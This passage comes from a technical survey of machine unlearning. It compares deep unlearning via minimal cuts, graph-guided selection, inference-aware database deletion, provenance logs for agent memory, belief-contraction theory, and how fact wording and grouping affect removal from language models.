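| Qwen | Targets and all supporting facts | 0.963 | 0.707 | 0.874 |
| Qwen | Targets and cuts | 0.926 | 0.745 | 0.886 |
| Gemma | Targets only | 0.552 | 0.888 | 0.740 |
| Gemma | Targets and all supporting facts | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gemma | Targets and cuts | 0.690 | 0.905 | 0.698 |

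Removing all the supporting facts ruined Gemma after a single pass through the forget set, and the same thing happened with NPO. The perfect path score is misleading because a path counts as broken when the model gets any of its facts wrong, and a model that can no longer answer questions gets all of them wrong. Gemma's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, probably because that test compares the probabilities of given answers and doesn't require the model to write anything.

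Selecting a cut avoided this collapse, but many of Gemma's paths remained. On Qwen, the cut's path score was close to that of removing everything, and its neighbour score was only slightly better.

Some of DUMIC's advantage over removing the targets alone comes from having more training examples. Wang and colleagues tested this on Qwen by expanding the targets-only forget set to 236 examples. With gradient ascent, this raised the path score from 0.799 to 0.871, compared with 0.926 for DUMIC, so the size of the forget set accounted for more than half of the original gain. DUMIC still had a higher path score with all five methods, by 0.033 to 0.167, but a lower neighbour score each time.

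The path score is an average, so it has the same weakness as recall. If a target has twenty supporting paths and a method breaks nineteen without changing the model's confidence in the last one, the target scores 0.95, but it can still be inferred from the remaining path.

The search also misses paths. It found at least one valid path for 93% of the targets on Gemma and 96% on Qwen, up from 76% and 91% without the Jacobian lens. One path is enough for a target to count as covered, so the search can miss many paths even when coverage is high. On Gemma, it ended with 1,376 valid paths, while the reference graph yielded 2,794, and a cut can't be expected to break paths that the search never found.

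Results were worse for larger requests. On Qwen, the path score averaged across the five methods was 0.99 with 50 targets, 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200. SimNPO's score fell from nearly 1 to 0.49. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search may have covered the additional targets less well. The decline is still discouraging, because 200 facts about one series of novels is a small request.

### Derivations that are not paths

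In DUMIC, a derivation is a chain of facts from the target's subject to its object. Many derivations have this form, but rules can combine facts in other ways. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla won the three medals in a race, and the target is that Anna won gold. Anyone who knows that Anna won a medal, Ben won silver and Carla won bronze can infer it. Each of these facts links the race directly to one person, so no ordinary chain from the race to Anna contains all three. DUMIC would probably miss this derivation, but the method of Wu and colleagues would find it, provided somebody had written down the rule.

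DUMIC can also remove too much. It breaks every route from subject to object in the combined graph, and some of those routes may mix facts from different paths that together imply nothing.

Because of these limitations, DUMIC only has to solve an easy minimum-cut problem. *Causality and Minimal Supports in Recursive Datalog* shows that a single rule of another kind, even a non-recursive one, is enough to make the problem NP-hard. For example, there might be a public list of friendships that must stay and a private list of who attended a party. The target is "two friends both attended", and each pair of friends at the party gives one derivation. Breaking every derivation requires deleting the attendance of at least one person in each pair. Doing this with the fewest deletions is the vertex cover problem, a standard NP-hard problem.

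Software often solves such problems quickly in practice, so DUMIC's larger difficulty is finding the derivations. Its search took an average of 80 seconds per target on Qwen and 158 seconds on Gemma, but missed some derivations.

### Support routes between training examples

*Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (Khan, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) works with training examples instead of facts. It uses the term "support routes" to mean the ways other examples help someone recover a target. For example, if a company's model has to forget that Acme Corp plans to buy BetaAI for $850 million, another document might put the value of Acme's largest strategic investment this year at approximately $850 million.

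Their ideal forget set combines the retraining view with the idea of derivations. Let M be a measure of how easily someone can recover the target from a model. The support that example j gives is:

- M(model trained on all the data) − M(model trained without j)

The ideal forget set contains the examples that the request names, plus every other example whose support reaches a small threshold.

This definition misses duplicated information. If two documents each reveal the whole acquisition, retraining without either one leaves the target about as easy to recover as before, so both have almost no support and stay in the training data. The formula identifies what *Causality and Minimal Supports in Recursive Datalog* calls "counterfactual causes", facts whose deletion alone destroys the answer. Such a fact must belong to every minimal witness. No fact does for Camila and Wyatt, so testing deletions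 one fact at a time would identify nothing to remove.

Khan and colleagues couldn't calculate the ideal set, because that would require retraining the model once for every example. Their system, GraphSU, links examples that mention the same people, relationships or answers, have similar meanings, or push the model in similar directions during training. It then spreads a score from the examples named in the request along these links. It adds the highest-scoring neighbours to the forget set, but unlearns them less strongly than the named examples.

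These links indicate similarity, which is weaker than implication. Examples can be similar without revealing anything about each other, and dissimilar examples can together imply the target. The graph therefore doesn't show which combinations of examples are enough to derive the target, so it can't be used to calculate a cut.

GraphSU still helped on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. When Khan and colleagues removed only the named examples, GPT-2 Medium revealed the target in response to 93% of prompts. With GraphSU, the rate fell to 47%. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, it fell from 94% to 13%.

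Khan and colleagues designed the templates for those prompts. They also had another language model write new questions without seeing the templates or the graph. On these questions, GraphSU reduced GPT-2 Medium's leakage by only 12 to 14 percentage points, for example from 76% to 62%. The smaller reduction is probably a better guide to what a determined user would find. Khan and colleagues do not claim certified erasure, and each of their results comes from a single training run.

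### What else must go, and why

Deep unlearning gives a definite answer in cases that the other two views leave open. If the target is the fact that Ruth is Mia's grandmother, one of the two parent facts must also be removed, because together they imply the target.

A developer can explain each deletion by showing which derivation of the target would survive if the deleted fact stayed. A fact that belongs to no minimal witness can stay, however closely it resembles the target. The requester also learns which facts would be lost before anyone changes the model, and can compare one cut with another.

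This also helps against people who spread their questions over several conversations. The definition concerns the facts the model retains, so the order of the questions doesn't matter, nor does whether any single response looks suspicious.

All this assumes that the facts and rules are correct, which is easy to ensure for an invented family. Even so, neither of the other views specifies how much a developer has to remove beyond the named fact.

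### The cost of removing supporting facts

One objection to this view is that the supporting facts are usually true and harmless, and other people may want the model to keep them. If Camila asks a company to remove the fact that Wyatt is her child, the model may also have to forget that Xavier is Wyatt's father, which neither Wyatt nor Xavier asked for.

Under the retraining view, this is damage. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) uses the term "collateral forgetting" for predictions on other examples that get worse although retraining would have preserved them. A model retrained without the documents that name Wyatt as Camila's child could normally still name Wyatt's father.

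The published scores also leave out much of this loss. Wu and colleagues exclude the closest minimal set when they calculate accuracy, and Wang and colleagues exclude a target's own supporting facts from its neighbour score. These exclusions make sense if the aim is to measure unnecessary damage. But on Qwen, DUMIC by design added 136 supporting facts to the forget set along with the 100 targets, and someone who needed those facts would count forgetting them as a loss.

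A defender of deep unlearning can reply that the definition states what would have to be removed before the target could no longer be derived, but doesn't require anyone to remove it. The developer may decide that too much would be lost. She can also declare some facts off limits to deletion. Freire and colleagues allow for this in databases by marking whole tables as closed to deletion. They found that such a restriction can make an easy problem hard or a hard one easy.

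When the protected facts imply the target by themselves, as the facts about Camila's marriage and Wyatt's father do, *Causality and Minimal Supports in Recursive Datalog* treats the number of deletions required as infinite. The developer then has to tell Camila that as long as the model keeps those two facts, it will be possible to infer that Wyatt is her child. She may not welcome this answer, but it is more honest than deleting one sentence and reporting success.

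This reply is a convincing defence of the definition but a poor argument for requiring deep unlearning in every case. Someone can accept the calculation and still prefer a model that keeps the supporting facts and just stops outputting the target, especially when the target is only mildly sensitive.

*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) presents a method of this kind, called NEDS, which trains a model to stop giving the target while keeping its answers about closely related facts the same. In tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using facts from the public database Wikidata, NEDS scored a perfect 1.000 for forgetting on both direct questions and questions that required two or three steps of reasoning. Its score for keeping unrelated facts was 0.698, compared with 0.728 before unlearning. When the questions reversed the relationship, for example by giving the answer and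 asking for the subject, the forgetting score was only 0.725.

NEDS did well on these measures without removing any supporting facts. But the multi-step questions test whether the model will combine the facts itself. A user can ask for the related facts one at a time and combine them without the model's help, because NEDS is designed to keep those facts available.

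## Which inferences must be blocked and whether they can be found

Deep unlearning counts as failed if any derivation of the target survives, even one that was available before the model saw the target. Retraining permits every inference from the remaining data. Database researchers have proposed an intermediate standard that blocks only the inferences that became possible after the deleted data arrived.

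### The pre-insertion baseline

In *Meaningful Data Erasure in the Presence of Dependencies*, Chakraborty, Kaminsky and colleagues (2025) require that a deleted value be no easier to infer than it was before anyone stored it. Suppose a table has columns for name, city and area code, and everyone knows that area codes in Irvine, California, are 714 or 949. Alice stores her area code, 949, and later adds her city, Irvine. When she deletes the area code, the city must be deleted too, because it narrows the code to two possibilities and wasn't in the table when she first stored the code. If she had stored the city first, the table would look the same just before the deletion, but the city could stay because people could already have made that inference before she stored the code.

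To make this precise, they define a dependency as a group of stored values that a rule links together. Let dep(c, t) be all the dependencies that bear on the value c at time t, either directly or through a chain of others. The deletion of c meets the standard if every dependency that remains was already there at the start:

- dep(c, after deletion) ⊆ dep(c, at insertion)

(A dependency counts only if all its values are present, so one has to put c back temporarily to calculate the left side.)

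Only a dependency that includes data stored after c can break this condition, which narrows the search. The system has to delete at least one value from each of these dependencies. Finding the smallest set of deletions is NP-hard, but Chakraborty and colleagues report that their method needed few extra deletions on average across five datasets. The method recalculates totals and other computed values instead of deleting them.

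Relying on timing has some odd effects. An update counts as a deletion followed by an insertion, so if Alice corrects a typo in her area code after adding her city, the city now counts as having come first. It is also unclear what should happen when someone enters a whole row at once, because two parts of the paper can produce different results in that case. One theorem counts only values stored later than the target, while the algorithm checks what anyone could infer just before the target arrived.

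### One salary, several clues

Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases*, give an example in which a value can be inferred in several ways. A company keeps this table:

| Employee | Team | Title | Level | Manager | Location | Salary band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | Ads | Software engineer | L4 | m10 | New York | B4 |
| e2 | Ads | Software engineer | L4 | m10 | New York | B4 |
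| e3 | Ads | Software engineer | L5 | m10 | New York | B5 |
| e4 | Infrastructure | Reliability engineer | L4 | m12 | Seattle | B4 |
| e5 | Ads | Software engineer | L4 | m10 | New York | B4 |

Employee e5 wants the company to delete her salary band. Erasing it from the table, and even from the disk, leaves three regularities that point to it:

- The company standardises pay for each type of job within a team.
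- Each level has a narrow range of salary bands.
- Each manager supervises a limited range of levels.

If the company treats all three as firm rules, it must also delete e5's level, her manager, and either her team or her title to block every inference. Deleting the level alone isn't enough, because someone could still guess her level from her manager's name, and then her band from her level.

The pre-insertion baseline can require deleting much less data. Suppose the company recorded everything else on her first day and the salary band a month later. Anyone could have made all these inferences before the band was in the table, so only the band has to be deleted. If the company recorded her level after the band, the level has to be deleted too, but her manager, team and title can stay.

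Retraining is even more lenient. A model retrained without e5's salary band would still be trained on the rest of the table, no matter when the company recorded it, and might well infer that she is in B4.

| Standard | Values to delete if the band came last | Values to delete if the level came last |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the band | Band | Band |
| No easier to infer than before insertion | Band | Band and level |
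| Not derivable at all | Band, level, manager, and team or title | The same |

*Preventing Inferences through Data Dependencies on Sensitive Data* (Pappachan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proposes a stricter standard than any of these, called full deniability, which counts anything that rules out even one possible value as a leak. In the paper's example, university staff in California can't earn more per hour than faculty, and the table shows a faculty member earning $200 an hour. Anyone can infer that Danny, a staff member, earns no more than that. Deep unlearning would allow this inference because it doesn't reveal Danny's actual rate of $70.

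They also tested how much hidden data can be inferred from the rest of a table. They hid each person's state of residence in a synthetic tax dataset with 14 columns and 10 known dependencies, then ran Holoclean, a data-repair program. It restored the correct state every time.

The pre-insertion baseline suits someone withdrawing her data, since it puts her back roughly where she was before she provided it. It is less useful to someone who wants knowledge removed. A capable model may be able to infer some hazardous knowledge from general science, and that knowledge is dangerous even if the model could already have guessed it before the data was added.

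The baseline is also awkward to apply to a language model. Developers usually shuffle the documents used in general training, so the order in which two facts appear in training is random. Developers could use publication dates instead. If a newspaper withdrew the article that first announced a merger, the developer would also remove later articles that discussed the merger, but keep earlier ones that hinted at it. Retraining without only the withdrawn article would keep the later articles as well.

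### Rules that nobody declared

Any standard that counts derivations needs a list of rules, and the list may be incomplete. Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) address this by measuring changes in belief. An outsider starts with some belief about e5's salary band, then sees V, the data that remains, and P, the pattern of deletions. The leakage is how far V and P shift that belief. This approach resembles differential privacy because it limits what the system adds to a person's knowledge, however much she already knew.

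Let Σ be the rules that the company has declared and Σ* the rules that really hold. They propose guarantees of this form:

- Leak(V, P; Σ*) ≤ Leak(V, P; Σ) + Slack(V, P; Σ* ∖ Σ)

The first term on the right is the leakage through declared rules, which the system can control. The second term, the slack, is the leakage that undeclared rules might add. For example, the company may have overlooked the rule that only employees in B4 and above get a parking space. If the declared rules could raise an outsider's confidence by at most 5 percentage points and the undeclared ones by at most 20, the total rise would be at most 25.

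The slack is hard to quantify. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest relying on assumptions about how completely the declared rules cover the real ones, or on statistical confidence in rules that software has found in the data. Otherwise the company should report the slack as a remaining risk. But bounding what the undeclared rules reveal requires knowing a fair amount about them. The slack also has to cover anything that a declared and an undeclared rule reveal only in combination. The inequality is best read as a format for an honest claim, since Chakraborty and colleagues don't prove it for any particular measure of leakage.

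The definition of deep unlearning makes no allowance for inference rules that are missing from the developer's list. The invented family in EDU-RELAT didn't require one, because Wu and colleagues wrote the rules themselves. For a real model, a developer who reports that the target can no longer be derived has shown only that it can't be derived using the rules she listed.

A guarantee can also fail later, because new rows may strengthen a weak regularity or an updated model may get better at predicting the missing value from the others. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore want systems to keep checking after a deletion. Developers who continue to train a language model would need to do the same, because a new document could supply a premise that an earlier deletion removed.

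### Weak clues that add up

Dependencies vary in strength, but most existing systems treat them as either present or absent. In the salary table, all three of the other employees at level L4 are in band B4, so e5's level practically reveals her band. Her manager's name is a weaker clue because the manager's other three reports are at L4 or L5, which leaves both B4 and B5 possible. A system that treats the two clues alike will delete the manager's name for a small gain in privacy.

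Ignoring weak clues is risky too. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that e5 is in B4, which is odds of 1 to 4. She finds three independent clues, each twice as likely if e5 is in B4 as if e5 isn't. One clue changes the odds to 2 to 4, a probability of 33%. All three change them to 8 to 4, or 67%. A system that dismissed each clue as too weak would let the outsider go from doubting that e5 is in B4 to thinking it likely.

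Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that dependencies need weights, and that a planner should delete as little as possible while keeping the total leakage below a limit. They list this as an open problem. DUMIC's weights don't fill this gap because they measure the model's confidence in a fact, not how strongly the fact points to the target.

### What the gaps reveal

Extra deletions can reveal information about the target. Suppose e5's team and title predict e5's salary only when it is in band B3 or above, and the company deletes those two fields only in that case. Anyone who notices the two blanks can rule out B1 and B2. If all five bands seemed equally likely at first, the probability of B4 rises from a fifth to a third.

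Pappachan and colleagues describe a case where the gap left by hiding one value reveals another exactly. Bobby wants to hide his state, California. Danny has the same postcode, and his state is visible, so the system hides Danny's postcode to prevent a comparison. Someone who realises why that postcode is blank can infer that the two employees share it, and therefore that Bobby also lives in California. To avoid this problem, Pappachan and colleagues assume that people who query the database can't tell which values are sensitive.

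A company could instead delete the same columns whatever the salary, so that the blanks reveal nothing about the salary, but this destroys more data. Chakraborty and colleagues surveyed existing systems and found none that controls the deletion pattern directly. Most systems delete more than they need to.

This is a problem for deep unlearning because a minimal cut contains only the facts that must be removed to block the inference. If a model knows a lot about a family but can't name Wyatt's father or his brother, someone who knows the rules of kinship can ask which conclusion those two facts would both support. Neither recall nor DUMIC's path score would detect this leak. Removing some unrelated facts as decoys might help, but it would also remove more useful knowledge.

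### Agents that log what they used

The derivations discussed so far are visible to anyone who knows the rules. In practice, whether a developer can find them depends heavily on where the information is stored. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) defines deletion in a way that implicitly requires a company to track how it uses each person's data, which is feasible for information stored outside a model's weights.

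Many AI assistants and agents have this kind of memory. They store old messages, summaries and reusable procedures, and a program inserts the relevant ones into the model's input. The program can log which stored items were used to create each new one.

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) describes DelLM, a system built around such a log. For each question, DelLM retrieves up to five similar earlier messages and gives the model only these as context. It then records links from the question and each retrieved message to the reply. If the user later deletes "I live in Paris", DelLM also deletes every reply that had this message in its input, every reply that had one of those replies in its input, and so on. The limit on retrieval matters because if the model always saw the previous exchange, each reply would depend on the one before, and deleting one message would erase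 the rest of the conversation.

Ohrimenko tested DelLM on 100 invented people, each described in ten statements, and asked it to delete one statement per person. Accuracy on questions about the deleted facts fell from 100% to 2.5% with both small OpenAI models in the study. When the same models had an ordinary memory and were only asked to forget, they still answered 96% and 98.5% of the questions correctly. DelLM's accuracy on the other facts stayed at 100%.

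Deleting messages that resembled the request worked much less well. In a test on 20 of the people, it matched DelLM's forgetting only by deleting so many messages that accuracy on the other facts fell to 25.8%.

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that turn their records into summaries, saved outputs and skills. When a source is deleted or corrected, MemoRepair first withdraws everything derived from it, then rebuilds what it can from the remaining sources. Six existing memory systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items in use. MemoRepair left none, which its design guarantees as long as the log is complete. But after deletions, it restored only 22.4% of the items it considered repairable in one set of tasks and 5.1% in another.

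The guarantee depends heavily on a complete log. When Zhao and colleagues dropped 1% of the links, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use, and when they dropped 5%, 61.8% did. A single missing link can hide a series of later items, because the system never reaches anything derived through it.

Withdrawing everything downstream can also destroy a summary that has plenty of other support. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Unlearning*, describe a gentler method called reference counting. Their system keeps a count for each shared item, lowers it when a supporting memory disappears, and deletes the item when the count reaches zero. (Their formula would delete every derived item, so it doesn't match this description.) They tested the memory on three sets of medical questions:

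| Question set | Accuracy on deleted material, before and after | Accuracy on retained material, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 78% → 14% | 54% → 56% |
| MedMCQA | 84% → 30% | 92% → 90% |
| MedReason | 68% → 26% | 64% → 64% |

Provenance polynomials from databases help explain when each method is correct. Deleting everything downstream is correct for an item that needs all its sources, such as xy, while counting is correct for an item that any one source can support, such as x + y. Counting wrongly keeps an item that needs both x and y when x is deleted, because the count only falls from two to one even though the item's sole derivation is gone. A summary kept because it has other support may also still contain a phrase from the deleted message. Ohrimenko suggests rewriting each affected summary from the remaining messages, which avoids both problems.

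### Influence without implication

Even a complete log shows only which items were in the model's input when it wrote something, not which items imply a fact. Ohrimenko gives the example of a user who writes "I live in Paris" and, separately, that she usually runs beside the Seine. DelLM records no link between these messages because the user wrote both. If she deletes the first, the second stays and still suggests where she lives. DelLM can also delete too much, because it removes any reply that had the Paris message in its input, even if the model didn't use that message.

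To remove every derivation from an agent's memory, a developer therefore still needs rules about which statements imply others. She can at least apply those rules to text she can read, and she knows she has all of it.

A model's weights don't list the facts it learned or the ways it can combine them. A training log wouldn't supply this either, though it could record which documents the developer used and when. Researchers have to question the model and guess from its answers how it could derive the removed fact, as DUMIC does, and they may miss many derivations. If they find none, it may be because the model can no longer derive the fact or because their questions were poor.

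Experiments that treat memory and weights separately show that repairing a model's memory does little to remove knowledge from its weights. Zhao and colleagues measured how well invalid material had been removed from a skill stored in a model's weights. Repairing the memory alone raised the score from 8.7 to 12.5 out of 100, and adding an unlearning method for the weights raised it to 86.4. On MedQA, the complete system of Wang and colleagues, which also adjusts the weights, still correctly answered 73% of the questions it was meant to forget, compared with 89% before. A model could answer many of these exam questions from general medical knowledge, so the 73% partly reflects knowledge that retraining would also have preserved.

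A provenance-based definition can therefore be used in agent memory, where a developer with a list of rules can calculate what must be removed. The definition is still clear when applied to model weights, but successful removal is harder to confirm. One surviving derivation proves that the removal failed, whereas a search that finds none is only weak evidence that it worked. A developer could reasonably report which facts and rules she checked and treat everything else as unverified.

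### Giving up a belief

Even if all the facts and rules were known, someone would still have to choose which to give up, as the several minimal cuts for Camila's family showed. Philosophers and logicians have studied this choice in a more general form. In *On the Logic of Theory Change* (1985), Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson asked how a rational person should stop believing something that her other beliefs imply. They called this operation contraction.

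Take a person with three beliefs: Ruth is Daniel's parent, Daniel is Mia's parent, and a parent's parent is a grandparent. She wants to stop believing that Ruth is Mia's grandmother. The method has three steps:

1. Find every largest subset of her beliefs that doesn't imply the unwanted one. Here, these are the three possible pairs.
2. Select the best of these subsets.
3. Keep only the beliefs that all the selected subsets share.

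If she selects one pair, she gives up a single belief. If she thinks the two pairs containing the grandparent rule are equally good, she keeps only the rule and loses both facts about parents. If she can't choose between any of the three, she keeps nothing. Under this theory, she loses more beliefs when she can't choose, whereas software that looks for the smallest set of beliefs to remove would pick one of the tied options arbitrarily and lose fewer.

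Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson applied the method to sets of beliefs that contain everything they imply, and proved that it produces exactly the operations that satisfy six conditions. Most of the conditions are hard to dispute. For example, contraction must not add beliefs, and it must change nothing if the person never held the unwanted belief.

The most controversial condition, called recovery, requires that adding the unwanted belief back restore everything that was lost. It holds because a set that contains "Daniel is Mia's parent" also contains the weaker statement "if Ruth is Mia's grandmother, then Daniel is Mia's parent", and contraction keeps the weaker statement. This would be a problem for unlearning, because anyone who already knew the target could combine it with such statements to get back the supporting facts that the developer had removed.

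Kernel contraction, the method that resembles deep unlearning, suits databases better because it can start from a plain list of beliefs. Sven Ove Hansson introduced it in 1994. Its kernels correspond to minimal witnesses, and its incision function selects which beliefs to remove from them. In the example, the only kernel contains all three beliefs. If the person drops "Daniel is Mia's parent" and later relearns that Ruth is Mia's grandmother, the dropped belief doesn't return.

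Both theories allow her to give up the grandparent rule and keep the two facts. A developer would gain very little from doing this, because even if a model could perhaps be made to forget what a grandparent is, its users would still know and could draw the conclusion themselves. Unlearning therefore has to treat the rules as protected and choose only among the facts when deciding what to remove.

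Neither theory determines which belief to give up, because the selection in step 2 and the incision function must both come from outside the logic. Gärdenfors and Makinson later proposed ranking beliefs by entrenchment, which is how reluctant the person is to give each one up. The ranking plays much the same role as the weights in a minimum-cut calculation. Logic restricts it a little, since a belief must rank at least as high as anything that implies it. For example, "Ruth has a child" can't rank below "Ruth is Daniel's parent", because nobody can consistently give up the first and keep the second. But neither of the two facts about parents implies the other, so logic doesn't rank them. A genealogist tracing Ruth's descendants and a school that needs to know who Mia's parents are could reasonably rank them in opposite orders.

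## When two statements count as the same fact

Minimal cuts and kernel contraction both start from a list in which each fact appears once, but training data does not come as such a list. A family newsletter might state that Ruth is Daniel's parent, an obituary in German might repeat it, and a school form might list Daniel as Ruth's child. Someone has to decide whether these documents contain one fact or three before anyone can calculate what to remove.

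### Three tests of sameness

Under the simplest test, two statements are the same fact if one copies the other's text, perhaps ignoring punctuation and capital letters. Jha and colleagues used this kind of test when they searched a training corpus for song lyrics.

A second test reduces each statement to a triple, which consists of two people or things and the relation between them. This requires identifying who or what each name refers to and matching the connecting words to a relation on a fixed list. Two statements count as the same fact if they produce the same triple.

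The third test is mutual implication. Given a set R of background rules, statements p and q are the same if both of these hold:

- p and R together imply q
- q and R together imply p

Suppose the newsletter says "Ruth is Daniel's parent", which gives the triple (Ruth, parent of, Daniel). Ruth's surname is Levy, and one background rule says that X is a parent of Y exactly when Y is a child of X. The table shows which statements in other documents count as the same fact under each test:

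| Statement | Copied text | Same triple | Mutual implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ruth is Daniel's parent" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Daniel has Ruth as a parent" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Ruth ist ein Elternteil von Daniel" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Mrs Levy is Daniel's parent" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Daniel is Ruth's child" | No | No | Yes |

The last statement fails the second test because it gives (Daniel, child of, Ruth). A list of relations that defined "child of" as the reverse of "parent of" would solve this, but only by building the rule into the list. Reversed relations also cause problems in practice, since NEDS's forgetting score was weaker on reversed questions.

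All the entries for the second and third tests assume that the names refer to the same people. If another family's newsletter contained the same sentence about a different Ruth and Daniel, the copied-text test would wrongly treat two facts as one.

Mutual implication matches most people's idea of "the same fact" best, but it depends heavily on what counts as background knowledge. "Ruth is Daniel's mother" implies "Ruth is Daniel's parent", but the reverse holds only for someone who already knows that Ruth is a woman. The two statements are therefore the same fact only if the background includes her sex. If the background also includes that Naomi is Daniel's full sister, then "Ruth is Naomi's parent" and "Ruth is Daniel's parent" imply each other, although nobody would call them the same fact. If the background included everything the model knows, all the facts it knows would count as the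 same fact.

The background should therefore contain general rules and leave out facts about particular people. Even this restriction fails in mathematics, because any theorem implies any other given the axioms. The test would treat 2 + 2 = 4 and Fermat's Last Theorem as the same fact.

### The same fact from an independent source

Suppose the publisher asks a developer to remove the newsletter, but nobody has asked to remove the school form, which says "Daniel is Ruth's child".

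Under the retraining view, the developer can leave the form in the training data, and the model may go on stating the fact, as with the professors who appear in all five DUSK documents. Under Triantafillou and colleagues' broader definition, the developer would also remove the form if it "captures" the unwanted knowledge. To decide whether it does, the developer needs a test for when two statements count as the same fact.

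Under the output view, it doesn't matter where the model learned the fact. If "Daniel is Ruth's child" reveals the target, the model must not output it. Deciding which responses count as leaks therefore includes testing whether they state the same fact as the target.

Deep unlearning also ignores the source, and it can handle the form in two ways. If the developer assigns both statements to a single fact t, then t must be removed. If she treats the form's statement as a separate fact f, the rule about parents and children gives the target the polynomial t + f, and every cut must contain both. The two approaches lead to the same removal, but they describe partial success differently. Suppose the model no longer says that Ruth is Daniel's parent but still says that Daniel is her child. If the statements are two facts, the model has lost one of them, but if they are a single fact, it is unclear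 whether the model has lost it.

The dangerous mistake is to list t and f separately and leave out the rule that connects them. The developer will then calculate that removing t is enough, even though anyone who can read the form's statement can still tell that Ruth is Daniel's parent.

### Identifiers and schemas

Database designers mostly settle these questions before they consider provenance. They write a schema, which defines the tables and what each column means, and they give each person or thing an identifier. In a population register, Ruth might be person 1041 and Daniel person 1042. A table of parents and children then records that Ruth is Daniel's parent as the row (1041, 1042). A clerk enters the same row whether the birth certificate is in English or German, and whichever person it mentions first. If the row is already there, the database can reject the duplicate.

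A provenance polynomial then assigns a variable to that row. The earlier result that equivalent queries have the same minimal witnesses concerns different queries over stored rows, so it assumes someone has already decided what each row states.

Databases have some of this problem too. When two companies merge their customer lists, someone has to decide whether "R. Levy" and "Ruth Levy" are the same customer. Glavic's query about coffee drinkers returned a single "Peter" for both a student and a teacher because it selected names, which don't identify people reliably.

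A language model has no schema or identifiers, so anyone applying a provenance-based definition to it must first turn sentences into facts.

### Errors in turning sentences into facts

This step involves several decisions:

1. Find the statements in a document or in the model's responses.
2. Work out whom or what each name and pronoun refers to.
3. Match each statement to a relation, in the right direction.
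4. Keep any qualification, such as a date, a "not" or a sign that the text is fiction.

Any of these can go wrong. The French sentence "Ruth est un parent de Daniel" may mean only that Ruth is his relative, and a careless translation would turn it into the false claim that she is his parent. "Ruth was Daniel's foster parent until 2010" could lose both "foster" and the date.

If the developer treats two statements of the same fact as separate facts, she may remove one and leave the other. If she merges two facts into one, perhaps because two women are called Ruth Levy, she may delete information about someone who never requested removal. The merged list can also contain invalid derivations, since it combines one woman's children with the other's husband. Merging whenever she is in doubt could reduce leaks, but it would also remove more knowledge that should stay.

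Even a small error rate can make it unlikely that a program will find every document that states a fact. Suppose the program recognises 95% of the statements of a fact, and 20 documents state it. If the errors are independent, the probability that it recognises all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In the other 64% of cases, it leaves at least one of them off the list.

Researchers who write their own datasets also have to choose what counts as one fact. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, count each question-answer pair in TOFU, a dataset about invented authors, as one piece of knowledge. One pair includes an author's name, home city and genre, which would take at least three triples. They also had a language model paraphrase every item. In the original answer, this author "specializes in" true crime, while the paraphrase refers to his "exceptional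 work" in it. A reader would probably accept these as the same answer, but neither strictly implies the other.

### Wording and grouping during training

Wu and Chaudhuri also helped define deep unlearning. In the new study, they and Garov asked how the training text affects later removal. They extended TOFU and the invented family from the earlier work, which now had 862 facts about 100 people. They trained copies of the same model on the same facts, changing only how the text stated them.

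Even before any unlearning, the models recalled a fact less well when it was paraphrased. After training on one wording of each fact about the family, a Llama model with 7 billion parameters gave the correct key word an average probability of 0.95 in that wording, but only 0.47 in a wording it hadn't seen. With three wordings in training, the probability in an unseen wording rose to 0.68. The gap was far larger on TOFU, at 0.99 against 0.12, but there the model had to reproduce a whole reference answer, and a long correct answer can be worded in many ways.

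They then used gradient ascent or the task vector method to try to remove 100 randomly chosen facts about the family, giving the method three new wordings of each fact. They ran each method at increasing strengths and measured how fast the model lost the targets compared with the other facts. A score of 0.5 means the model lost both at the same rate, and a higher score means the removal was more selective. The other model in the table, Gemma, has 2 billion parameters.

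| How the training text stated the facts | Llama, gradient ascent | Llama, task vector | Gemma, gradient ascent | Gemma, task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording of every fact | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Three wordings of the targets, one of the rest | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| One wording of the targets, three of the rest | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Three wordings of every fact | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
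| Paragraphs that mix many facts | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Paragraphs with one fact per sentence | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

Targets with three wordings were harder to remove, as expected if each wording leaves its own trace. But removal became slightly easier when every fact had three wordings. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that varied wording leads a model to store facts in a more organised way, separately from particular sentences. Repetition could also explain the result, because three wordings gave the model three times as many examples of each fact in the same number of passes. The comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

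How facts were grouped mattered much more than how they were worded. When the training text was paragraphs about each person, often with several facts in a sentence, the methods could barely remove one fact without removing the others at the same rate. Removing all the facts about ten people was easier, with scores of 0.55 to 0.59. Giving each fact its own sentence helped even more. In this experiment, the methods often removed a unit closer to a paragraph than to a triple.

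That is a problem for removing single facts from real models, because most text resembles the paragraphs. Someone might want a model to forget her children's names but keep the account of her career, though every biography of her contains both. The study covers only facts learned in short additional training, so it doesn't show what happens to facts that appeared thousands of times in general training. Yu and colleagues found that the order of training can determine whether a second wording disappears with the first, which is another reason not to expect a single answer for all models.

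### Removal across languages

Translations are a useful test because they can preserve the triple while changing nearly every word. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark covering 174 combinations of language and script and 25 kinds of paraphrase. They trained 81 models, each in one language, on material that included TOFU's fictitious authors. For each model, they also trained a reference model without the forget set.

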